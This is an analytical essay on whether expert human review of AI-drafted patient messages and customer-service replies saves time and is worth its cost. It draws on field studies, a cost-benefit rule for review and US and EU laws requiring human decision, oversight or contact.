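For each test message, software compared the AI's draft, sentence by sentence, with a clinician's reply. It calculated the share of the draft that the clinician could keep and the share of her reply that the draft already contained. The editing score is the harmonic mean of the two shares (twice their product divided by their sum). Suppose two sentences in a ten-sentence draft match sentences in the clinician's five-sentence reply. She could keep 20 percent of the draft, and the draft contains 40 percent of her reply, so the score is 0.27. To turn the draft into her reply, she would delete eight sentences and write three.

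The best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26, and the best of the smaller models that the researchers trained scored 0.25. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 25 to 26 percent reduction in editing. But when they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored only 0.24. A colleague's reply is presumably good enough to send in most cases, so low scores mostly reflect differences in how clinicians answer the same message. A busy reviewer may well approve a sensible reply that she would have written differently. The score also counts deleting a sentence as the same amount of work as writing one.

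The study is more informative about what the drafts contain. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 percent of their replies, but models without special training or instructions did so in only 2 percent of drafts. The same models gave a medical assessment in 89 percent of drafts, while clinicians did so in 34 percent of replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medicine might call for a change of diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. A draft that already gives an answer is of almost no use to a reviewer who wants to ask a question like that.

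The same article reports that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves, but the study did not time anyone. The hospital does not allow the researchers' models on live messages, although Dartmouth says its portal uses AI to draft replies. In the article, Tim Burdick, a family physician who worked on the study, says physicians he works with report that drafts save about 25 percent of their time on shorter messages. He thinks a physician who has to edit 75 percent of a message may lose time, and guesses that drafts will bring a substantial benefit only once physicians edit less than 30 percent of the content. The 75 and 30 percent figures are shares of the text in a message, so they are not values of q, which counts whole drafts.

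### Less effort without less time

Clinicians can find drafts helpful even when they don't save time. In the Stanford pilot, where replies got no faster, the average task load score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and the average work exhaustion score fell from 1.95 to 1.62 out of 4. Only 45 percent of the clinicians completed both surveys, and the pilot had no comparison group, so the true effect may be smaller. But *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also found that many clinicians felt less burdened, although time savings were inconsistent.

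One likely reason is that reading and correcting a draft is less tiring than writing one from scratch. The eye surgeons rated writing from scratch as the most demanding method, and one said she kept wondering whether she was forgetting something. They rated giving instructions as the least demanding, although it took longer than editing the text directly.

Such relief has some value in a profession with high rates of burnout. But a clinic that cuts staff because clinicians say the drafts help could end up with more work than its clinicians have time for. The Ohio State physicians also show that poor drafts can increase mental effort.

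### Suggestions for customer-service staff

The clearest time savings come from customer service. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a company that sells business software. An assistant built on GPT-3 suggested replies during live chats, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. Access to the assistant let agents resolve 15 percent more problems per hour on average.

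The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, and 1,636 of the agents received it. The researchers compared each agent's results before and after receiving it, using agents without access to account for other changes over time. Chats, which had averaged 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction barely changed.

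Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents followed only 38 percent of the assistant's suggestions. The fifth of agents who followed the fewest in their first month still became about 10 percent more productive, and the fifth who followed the most gained close to 25 percent. Some of the gain seems to have come from learning, because agents who had used the assistant for several months still finished chats faster during outages than they had before it arrived. The formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only the time spent on the current reply.

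With AI suggestions, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36 percent more problems per hour, but the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. The most skilled agents also resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. The researchers say the suggestions may have distracted these agents or tempted them to accept an adequate reply instead of thinking of a better one.

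Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, ran a larger experiment at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. Over four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 of 5,940 agents, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. These agents used a suggestion in about 22 percent of chats and usually sent it unedited. In a separate Alibaba experiment, AI handled chats by itself.

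Agents with access to the assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9 percent faster, but whole chats were only 1.1 percent shorter, a saving of about five seconds in a chat of nearly eight minutes. Identifying the problem takes only about half a minute on average. Agents may then have to contact the seller or get approval for a solution, and the assistant could not speed up those steps. Customers' ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, normally 38 percent, did not change.

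These are the average effects of having access to the assistant, including for agents who ignored it. The researchers also estimated the effect of using it, by comparing an agent who uses a suggestion in every chat with one who uses none. By this estimate, the assistant cut the time to identify the problem by 27.6 percent and chat length by 4.1 percent, and raised ratings by 0.18 points, but still had no effect on repeat contacts. The assistant gave agents no new powers to solve problems, so customers may simply have enjoyed quicker, smoother conversations with the same result.

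The agents who had the best ratings before the experiment did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell by 0.28 points, and the share of their customers who came back rose by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues think the assistant led these agents to switch more often to other customers' chats, leaving the first customer waiting. These agents did reply more slowly in the later stages of a chat with the assistant, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. The evidence that they spent more time in other chats is weaker (P < 0.1).

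The ratings of the weakest fifth of agents rose by 0.81 points, which is surprisingly large for a tool they used in 39 percent of their chats. Unusually good or bad ratings in one month tend to move back towards the average in the next, which could look like an effect of the assistant. Comparing these agents with similar agents who lacked access should remove this problem. The software company's best agents also declined slightly in quality, so the direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. All the Taobao agents had been in the job for less than a year, so even the best of them were still beginners.

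Neither study counted wrong statements to customers. Repeat contacts are a useful substitute, but they miss customers who believe a wrong answer.

### Why the savings differ so much

A reviewer who starts from a draft types less but still has to look things up. Before the Stanford pilot, clinicians spent an average of 113 seconds reading and then 147 seconds writing each reply. If checking a draft properly takes at least those 113 seconds, then r is at least 0.43, and replies can become at most 2.3 times as fast. The real limit is lower because the reviewer must also read the draft. The eye surgeons, by contrast, were answering general questions and had no patient records to open.

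An organisation can reduce r without making the check less thorough by showing the evidence beside the draft. But r also falls when reviewers skip the evidence. Average handling times fall in both cases, so a clinic whose reviewers are getting faster should also test whether they still catch errors.

Better models mainly reduce q. The Ohio State drafts came from GPT-3.5, which had no access to doctors' notes, and drafts from newer models with the full record should need less correction. But all the timing studies described here used models now more than a year old, so they can't show how much less. In the invented clinic, cutting the share of bad drafts from 40 to 10 percent would reduce the average time from 216 to 144 seconds. Eliminating the remaining bad drafts would save only another 24 seconds, because the nurse would still spend 120 seconds checking each reply.

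T, the time a person needs without help, is shorter for skilled staff. A new support agent may take ten minutes to work out an answer that an experienced colleague can type in one. If checking the AI's answer takes 50 seconds, the beginner saves a lot of time and the expert almost none. But the beginner is also likely to be the worse reviewer. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists far more often than very experienced ones. The staff who save the most time may therefore also miss the most errors.

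The customer-service results also depend on agents being free to ignore the AI. An agent who sees that a suggestion is useless can write her own reply and lose only a second or two. If she must review every draft before it is sent, she also has to check drafts for messages she could have answered faster herself. The 15 percent gain at the software company is therefore a poor forecast for a company that makes its staff approve every reply.

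An organisation can measure how much time drafts save by withholding them from a random sample of messages and comparing the total time per message with and without them. The sample should be random because staff who choose which drafts to use tend to pick the easy ones. The comparison should count the time later spent correcting mistakes. It should also include messages that nobody answers, since reading unwanted drafts takes time.

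## When is expert review of every output worth its cost?

Review pays when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than what it costs. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, d the reviewer's detection rate (counting only the errors she also corrects), L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss per output is pL. With review it falls to p(1 − d)L, but the organisation also pays c. Review is therefore worth its cost when

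p·d·L > c

and the break-even error rate is c/(d·L).

Reviewers also turn some correct outputs into wrong ones. If a reviewer spoils a correct output with probability s, and the new error does as much harm as an old one, the condition becomes

p·d·L − (1 − p)·s·L > c

Even a small s matters because most outputs are correct, which gives the reviewer many chances to introduce an error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. It uses a single figure for all errors that remain after review, including any the reviewer introduced.

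The rule comes from work on machines that read cheques. In a 1957 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), the engineer C. K. Chow considered a machine that could either name a printed character or reject it as unclear. He assigned the highest loss to a misreading, a lower one to a rejection and the lowest to a correct reading, and had the machine choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The losses could differ between errors, since reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. In the simplest form of Chow's rule, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, and the machine answers only if its chance of being right is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the machine needs to be more than 80 percent sure. This is the review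 rule with L = 1 and d = 1, which assumes a perfect reviewer. That may be a fair assumption for a clerk looking at a smudged digit, but it is a bad one for physicians who correct a third of the errors they review.

Factories use the same arithmetic. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells an example from the statistician W. Edwards Deming about a television maker that tested every circuit it bought. A test cost 30 cents and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing saved money only if more than 1 percent of circuits were bad. Only 0.015 percent were, so the company was wasting $17.76 on each television. Deming advised inspecting everything or nothing. If all items are equally likely to be bad, and inspecting one reveals nothing about the others, the same choice is best for every item.

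### Two invented cases

All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Refund answer | Patient message |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an error (p) | 4% | 4% |
| Detection rate (d) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Loss from an uncaught error (L) | $30 | $5,000 |
| Cost of one review (c) | $1.50 | $6 |
| Loss prevented per review (p·d·L) | $0.72 | $60 |
| Break-even error rate | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| Expected loss left after review | $0.48 | $140 |

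The shop would pay $1.50 per reply to prevent 72 cents of loss, so it should not review every refund answer. Even a reviewer who caught every error would prevent only $1.20 of loss per reply, which is still less than the $1.50 cost.

The clinic spends $6 per message on review and gets $60 of benefit, although its reviewer is half as good at finding errors. But if she also spoils one correct draft in 100, she causes a loss of $48 per message, and the net gain falls from $54 to $6. If she spoils a little over 1.1 in 100, the gain disappears. An organisation that counts only caught errors will never notice this loss. Lonkar recommends recording how often reviewers change correct outputs unnecessarily.

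### Worth having and still inadequate

Review reduces the clinic's expected loss per message from $200 to $140. It is clearly worth its cost here, but it is also clearly a poor safeguard. Review can remove enough loss to justify its cost and still leave too much for the system to be safe enough.

Lonkar therefore makes a limit on serious errors a separate condition. The organisation chooses the limit before it sees any test results, and if no arrangement meets it, the system does not qualify to run on its own. Suppose the clinic will accept one wrong reply in 200. If its reviewer catches 30 percent of errors, fewer than 0.7 percent of drafts can be wrong. If the drafts' error rate stays at 4 percent, the clinic needs a reviewer who catches 87.5 percent of errors, and the evidence on message review gives little reason to expect one.

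A better AI may not greatly reduce the number of errors that get past review, because reviewers can respond by checking less. *Counting the Bandages* models checking as a search in which longer reading finds more errors, but with diminishing returns. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and ten hours to put right if she doesn't. To minimise the total time spent on checking and repairs, she should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10 percent are wrong, and under a minute if 1 percent are. In both cases, about 0.85 percent of drafts go out with an error. Once the AI's error rate falls below that level, she should stop checking, and only then do further improvements in the AI reduce the number of errors that get out. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but in general a reviewer who is sensibly saving time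 will use much of an improvement in the AI to work faster.

The rule also assumes that the clinic will use the AI. Suppose a clinician who writes her own reply costs $15 in time and makes a harmful mistake 2 percent of the time. Her expected cost per message is $115, compared with $146 for the AI draft plus review. The clinic would do better to have her write the replies, even though review makes the AI much less harmful. The AI draft plus review is cheaper only if her own error rate is above about 2.6 percent, so the clinic needs to measure that rate too.

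*The Checking Problem* (2026) similarly argues that in regulated firms, a tool is worth using even if people check everything, as long as checking is much faster than doing the work, as in copying fields from a document, but not if checking takes nearly as long as deciding. That is right about time, but a tool that saves no time could still be worth using if it led to fewer errors.

### What the averages hide

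Both d and L are averages over very different errors. It is safer to add up the kinds of error separately:

p₁·d₁·L₁ + p₂·d₂·L₂ + … > c

A reviewer who catches most typos but few missed emergencies has a respectable average detection rate but prevents very little harm. In the message simulation, most physicians missed the error involving ketoacidosis, which was the one most likely to kill a patient.

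Rare but very expensive errors can reverse the decision. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of the shop's wrong answers leads to a $100,000 legal claim. The average loss per error rises from $30 to about $130, so each review prevents an average loss of $3.12 instead of $0.72, and checking every reply becomes worth the cost. A pilot with 1,000 replies would contain about 40 errors, probably none of which would lead to such a claim, so the shop would keep using the $30 figure.

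Whether an output is worth reviewing also depends on which kind of error it might contain. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied software that predicts whether a stretch of the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They assumed that a missed warm day costs 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm three times as much. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of cool water is then worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong is above 1 percent, and a prediction of warm water when that chance is above 33 percent. By the same reasoning, a clinic should review a draft that tells a patient to rest at home at a much lower chance of error than one that sends the patient to hospital.

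Some harm cannot be undone, and putting a price on each error wrongly suggests that money could make up for it. Few people would accept a death because the review that would have prevented it cost slightly too much. A fixed limit on such errors, like Lonkar's, is better than a very large L, which nobody can estimate confidently.

One fault can also repeat itself thousands of times. The outdated help page misled every customer who asked about a purchase between 30 and 60 days old. This breaks Deming's all-or-nothing rule, because finding one such error reveals the others. Suppose the page spoils one reply in 50, and a reviewer recognises 60 percent of the spoiled replies. Auditing a random 200 replies would cost $300 and have a 91 percent chance of exposing the page. Deleting it would then save 60 cents on every later reply, so the audit would pay for itself after about 500 of them. The shop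 should not check every reply, but it would be foolish to check none. (The audit fails if the reviewer believes in the old policy herself.)

Finally, someone other than the organisation may bear the loss. If the AI wrongly tells a customer that she is too late to return a coat, she loses the price of the coat and the shop keeps the sale. A shop that counts only its own losses would put L at zero or below for this error and conclude that checking for it is a waste of money. The calculation is a fair guide to what the shop ought to do only if L includes the customer's loss.

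### When nobody knows the error rate

A new system has no track record, and an old one may behave differently with new patients or products. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow's rule performs badly when the estimated probabilities are far from the true ones, and the review rule does too.

*Counting the Bandages* calculates how many outputs must be checked to show that an AI is good enough to leave unchecked. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below the break-even rate, an organisation needs a run of correct outputs whose length is about 3 divided by the break-even rate. The required run is 35 replies for the refund answers and 748 for the patient messages.

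These numbers hold only if the auditors find every error. If they catch only 30 percent of errors, the clinic needs about 2,500 drafts in which they find none. The outputs must also be independent. Lonkar warns against treating invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials, and 35 replies about the same coat would not be separate trials either.

Until an organisation has this evidence, it has to guess how reliable the AI is. In the search model, overestimating reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. When finding an error takes five minutes on average, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, mostly in later repairs, compared with seven minutes for a reviewer who thinks it is ten times less reliable. This favours reviewing every output at first, at least where errors have serious consequences.

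Yu and colleagues tested a version of this policy by moving their river software to ten other measuring stations, where a detector for unfamiliar conditions flagged every case for review. Reviewing every case was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if the reviewer made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

### Do published risk levels give usable thresholds?

Several schemes tie the amount of oversight to what an AI system is allowed to do. Ye and colleagues describe four levels, from giving general information to drafting orders, and say a clinician must review and decide once a system makes recommendations about a particular patient. They expect later systems to carry out some low-risk steps without approval for each one, if a policy allows it in advance.

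The levels are a reasonable first way to sort outputs, but none includes an error rate at which review should start or stop. They also depend more on the type of task than on the stakes. Under these levels, the draft about the swollen leg and a reply about which sunscreen to use after a mole removal both need a clinician because both are personal advice. But a general leaflet on leg pain that omits the signs of a clot is at the lowest level, though it might reach thousands of people.

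Lonkar instead sorts errors by their consequences into five classes, from cosmetic to safety-critical or legally critical. An error's class depends on how the output is used. A wrong date may matter little in a search index but a great deal if it sets a filing deadline. This scheme fits the review rule better because it sorts errors by L, but Lonkar also leaves it to the organisation to set acceptable error rates.

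Ye and colleagues would prefer a system that answers 20 percent of cases with 99 percent accuracy to one that answers 80 percent with 80 percent accuracy. Out of 1,000 cases, the first system makes two errors and leaves 800 cases to people, while the second makes 160 errors and leaves 200. If people make no errors, the first is cheaper as long as handling a case costs less than about a quarter of the loss from an error. With the invented losses, that limit is about $1,300 per patient message, which is easily met, and about $8 per refund question, which may not be. Their preference is therefore sound for medicine but not necessarily for a shop.

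No scheme could set one threshold for every organisation, because the right threshold depends on c, d and L, which vary between organisations. But an organisation can use the levels to decide which of its outputs to estimate these values for first.

### The harm of waiting

Review before release delays every output, including the correct ones. If an AI correctly drafts "go to hospital today" on a Friday evening, the message might sit in a queue until Monday. If w is the average harm per output from waiting, review is worth its cost only when p·d·L is greater than c + w. For the invented patient messages, review gains $54 per message after its cost. If 2 percent of messages are urgent, an average of $2,700 of harm from the delay per urgent patient would cancel that gain.

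Queues grow quickly when experts are nearly fully occupied. In the simplest queueing model, if a doctor can check 20 drafts an hour and receives 16, each draft takes 15 minutes on average, including the wait. If she receives 19, the average is an hour. Her salary also understates the value of her time if routine drafts keep her from urgent ones. Lonkar lists queueing delay among the factors the simple rule leaves out.

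The delay from expert review counts against it only when the clinic would otherwise send the AI's draft at once. Patients who write to a clinic without AI also wait for a reply, so reviewing AI drafts need not make them wait longer than before. A clinic can also avoid part of the harm from delay by immediately sending every patient a fixed message, which clinicians have approved in advance, about when to call for emergency help.

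### Who should review?

Sharma and colleagues argue that doctors cannot review every answer if patients ask many questions. They suggest that trained staff such as nurse educators or patient counsellors check answers first and pass only the risky or ambiguous ones to a doctor. They cite an earlier study in which nurses in clinics with few resources were the first to answer patients in chat groups, though without AI.

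Suppose a nurse's check costs $2 and she passes 10 percent of drafts to a doctor, whose check costs $6. The average cost per message is then $2.60, compared with $6 if the doctor checks every draft. In the clinic, each percentage point of detection is worth $2 per message, so the $3.40 saving offsets a drop in the detection rate of at most 1.7 points. In the shop, a percentage point is worth about one cent per message. The shop should therefore choose the cheapest competent reviewer, if it reviews at all, while the clinic should choose whoever catches the most errors and give wages much less weight.

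Seniority is not a reliable guide to who will review an answer best. A nurse with the patient's record open and two minutes to read it may catch more errors than a doctor with 20 seconds. But she also needs to know when to leave the AI's answer alone. Yu and colleagues show that handing cases to a person improves accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the AI on those same cases. In their river data, that meant being right about 93 percent of the time. A first reviewer who can refer drafts to a doctor but not rewrite them can't introduce errors into correct ones, though each unnecessary referral takes some of the doctor's time.

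Sharma and colleagues did not test their proposal. A clinic could test it by planting the same errors in drafts for both groups and comparing how many each group catches.

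## When does the law require a person to review or take over?

An organisation may calculate that review is not worth its cost and find that the law requires a person anyway. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general rule that an expert must read everything an AI tells a customer or patient. Lawmakers have instead created four narrower duties, which are easy to confuse:

- A person must make the decision, as when a health insurer refuses to pay for treatment.
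- A person must be able to check the basis of the AI's advice.
- A person must be able to intervene by overriding or stopping the system.
- A customer must be able to reach a person.

Meeting one of these duties may not help with the others. For example, a shop may have a button in its chat window for reaching an employee but nobody checking what the chatbot tells people.

### Decisions that only a person may make

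*California SB 1120* (2024) bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide whether care is necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The reviewer has up to five business days, or 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat. A written refusal to the treating doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

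This makes her a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, and the law also describes what she must consider. Sign-offs at the pace reported at Cigna could not comply, but SB 1120 sets no minimum time, so a regulator would need the insurer's logs to prove a breach. The law is also unclear about whether software may approve requests. It says software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care, which seems to allow approvals, but the next sentence reserves every determination of medical necessity for a professional. Allowing automatic approvals would make sense, since a wrongly approved scan usually harms the patient less than a wrongly refused one.

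The American Medical Association describes three 2025 laws from other states that use different wording. In Nebraska, an algorithm cannot be the "sole basis" of a denial. In Texas, an automated system may not make a denial "wholly or partly". In Arizona, the insurer's medical director must individually review each denial and use independent medical judgement. Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy with a quick signature, because the insurer can argue that the doctor's agreement was a second basis. Arizona's may be the most durable, because it applies whatever software made the recommendation.

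Seven more states passed laws in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama are already in force. Those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's takes effect a year later. Georgia's law requires a licensed provider to review and approve any denial that AI produces, as Holland & Knight (2026) report. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "excessive State regulation" of AI, according to KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials*. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so these laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

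Prescribing is also reserved for people, because federal law requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe prescription drugs, and states license only people. An AI can draft a prescription, but a clinician has to issue it unless the state waives its rules, as Utah has done for some renewals. California's legislature passed two related bills in 2026. AB 1979 would stop healthcare providers from using AI to perform any licensed clinical function independently, and SB 903 would require licensed professionals to review and approve some uses of AI in mental healthcare, including triage. Both were awaiting the governor's signature in mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

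EU data-protection law covers more kinds of decision but allows more exceptions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises it. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in, give their side and contest the result. The rules are stricter for decisions based on health data.

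A wrong answer about a £90 refund would rarely be significant enough for Article 22. Advice also isn't a decision, at least until someone acts on it, but the EU's Court of Justice limited that argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. An organisation therefore can't assume that Article 22 doesn't apply just because a person signs off at the end of an automated process.

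### Advice that a clinician must be able to check

In the US, software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Congress made an exception in 2016 for some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency last revised on January 29, 2026, explains how it interprets the exception. The software must meet four conditions:

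1. It does not process medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the information the software needs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also show what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. In the case of the patient with the swollen leg, the nurse would have known to look up the surgical history if the system had shown that it had received none.

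Software for critical, urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the clinician probably won't have time to review anything. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can therefore qualify for lighter regulatory treatment, but one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours cannot. The boundary is uncertain because, as the National Law Review points out, FDA might consider many healthcare situations time-critical.

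The FDA also prefers software to offer a list of options, but it now says it will not enforce the device rules just because software gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. In a small trial by Spitzer and colleagues, a ranked list of diagnoses misled radiologists far more often than a single diagnosis did, which offers little support for the FDA's preference.

The larger weakness is that the exemption requires clinicians to be able to review the basis for a recommendation but doesn't require them to review it. FDA gives automation bias as a reason for excluding urgent uses, but the trials also found it in written cases with no patient waiting. Supplying the basis for a recommendation can even make the problem worse, as wrongly trusted citations seem to have done in Chanda and colleagues' experiment. A product with clear, plausible sources could satisfy the fourth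 condition and still mislead its users.

The exemption does not cover software that gives advice directly to patients. FDA considers such software a device, though it chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products. A clinic that lets an AI send its own replies may therefore change the software's legal status as well as the risk to patients.

More rules may follow. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's proposal to assess devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. This would improve on scales that consider only autonomy.

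### Systems that a person must be able to stop

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system with a button or something similar. The article says they should "remain aware" of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

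Article 14 does not require anyone to read each output before release. The measures have to suit the risk, so a supervisor who watches many conversations and can step into any of them might be enough. Baum and Laux would call this arrangement a "switch", which Article 14 can allow, whereas SB 1120 requires what they call a "gate".

Asking overseers to stay aware of automation bias probably won't help much, since even a course on AI did not protect the physicians in the ChatGPT trial. Giving overseers authority and support is more promising, if the support includes enough time to review the AI's advice. An overseer who has a stop button but must watch 40 conversations at once may not notice the errors she has the authority to stop.

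The high-risk category includes AI in many medical devices and software for triaging emergency patients, pricing health and life insurance, and assessing whether people are creditworthy. It does not include a shop's returns assistant. The duties do not apply yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as triage and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

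### A right to reach a person

California lets clinics choose between reviewing AI messages and labelling them. Under *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must tell them so and explain how to contact a person. Neither requirement applies if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

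Under this law, the clinic could send the reply about the swollen leg without anyone reading it first, as long as it had a notice at the top. If the nurse approved it first, the clinic could drop the notice. The patient would then lose a warning in exchange for a check that missed about two-thirds of the errors in the simulation of such messages. A clinic can easily prevent this by keeping the notice and the contact details on reviewed messages too.

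California's new customer service law, AB 1609, requires large businesses to let customers ask for a human agent, but it does not require them to check the AI. The governor signed it on September 28, 2026, and it applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue. According to the statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), these businesses must give Californian customers a simple way to ask for a human agent during regular business hours. They must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. They must also try to keep each later wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour, and they may not claim that a chatbot is human. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

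The legislature softened the bill before passing it. An early version would have required access to a person within five minutes and a formal process for complaints. In the final version, a business acts in good faith if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers cannot sue under it. Requests by email, web form or voicemail do not trigger the 15-minute limit, and hospitals are exempt for communications related to healthcare.

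The penalty is up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The statute does not explain how to count violations. If a court counted each stranded customer as a violation, the penalty for 1,000 customers could reach nearly $10 million. If it treated one badly designed chat system as a single violation, the maximum would be $5,000, which is trivial for a company of this size.

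*AB 1609* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, explains the demand for it by citing one company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81 percent would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. InternetWorks, which opposed the bill, objected that the same rules would cover very different services, from free apps to online marketplaces. The bill's final text excludes some free services.

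AB 1609 will mostly help customers who know that the chatbot has failed them. The customer with the coat didn't know, because the AI told her what she hoped to hear, so she had no reason to ask for a person. The right to reach a person helps when a chatbot refuses a request, goes in circles or misunderstands the customer, but it is much less useful when the chatbot confidently gives a wrong answer.

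### The airline's chatbot

Courts and tribunals can still hold a company responsible for such mistakes. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to an Air Canada web page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, applied for the reduction within days and sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to pay.

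The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which required that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and rejected this "remarkable submission". It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

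Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (The tribunal made two $10 mistakes in its sums, both in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been $20 higher.)

The decision is weaker as a precedent than its fame suggests, because it came from a small-claims tribunal, an employee represented the airline, and Air Canada did not submit the contract terms it relied on. National Magazine concluded that small claims courts will probably not set the rules on AI and corporate liability.

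The reasoning is still useful to other companies. The tribunal required reasonable care, which doesn't necessarily mean an employee must read every chat. A company that had tested its chatbot against its current policies and audited a sample of conversations would have had a better defence than Air Canada, which gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

Damages may also be smaller than customers expect. The tribunal aimed to put Moffatt in the position of someone who had never received the false information. The customer with the coat might therefore get back only her coat and her postage, because the correct answer was that she was too late for a refund. To claim the £90, she would need a different argument, such as that the chatbot's promise was binding.

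### Who is liable when a reviewer approves a mistake?

Air Canada had no reviewer to blame. But if the nurse approves the reply about the swollen leg and the clot reaches the patient's lungs, he might sue the nurse, the clinic and the software company. In US negligence law, which varies by state, an employer is usually liable for its employees' carelessness at work. Whether the nurse was careless depends on what a reasonably competent nurse would have done in her position. The software company could argue that it sold a drafting tool, and that her failure to correct the draft was a "superseding cause", a later event that ends the company's responsibility.

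That argument is the main reason to worry that review duties shift blame to clinicians. The more clearly a rule gives the clinician the final decision, the easier it is for everyone else to blame her. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) analyses a bill meant to prevent this. The bill's author says that employers press health workers to defer to AI, and that the workers then risk being blamed when its recommendations fail. California already bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also bar them from arguing that a health worker's failure to override the AI ends their own liability. The health worker could still be sued, but the developer and the clinic using the AI would remain in the case with her.

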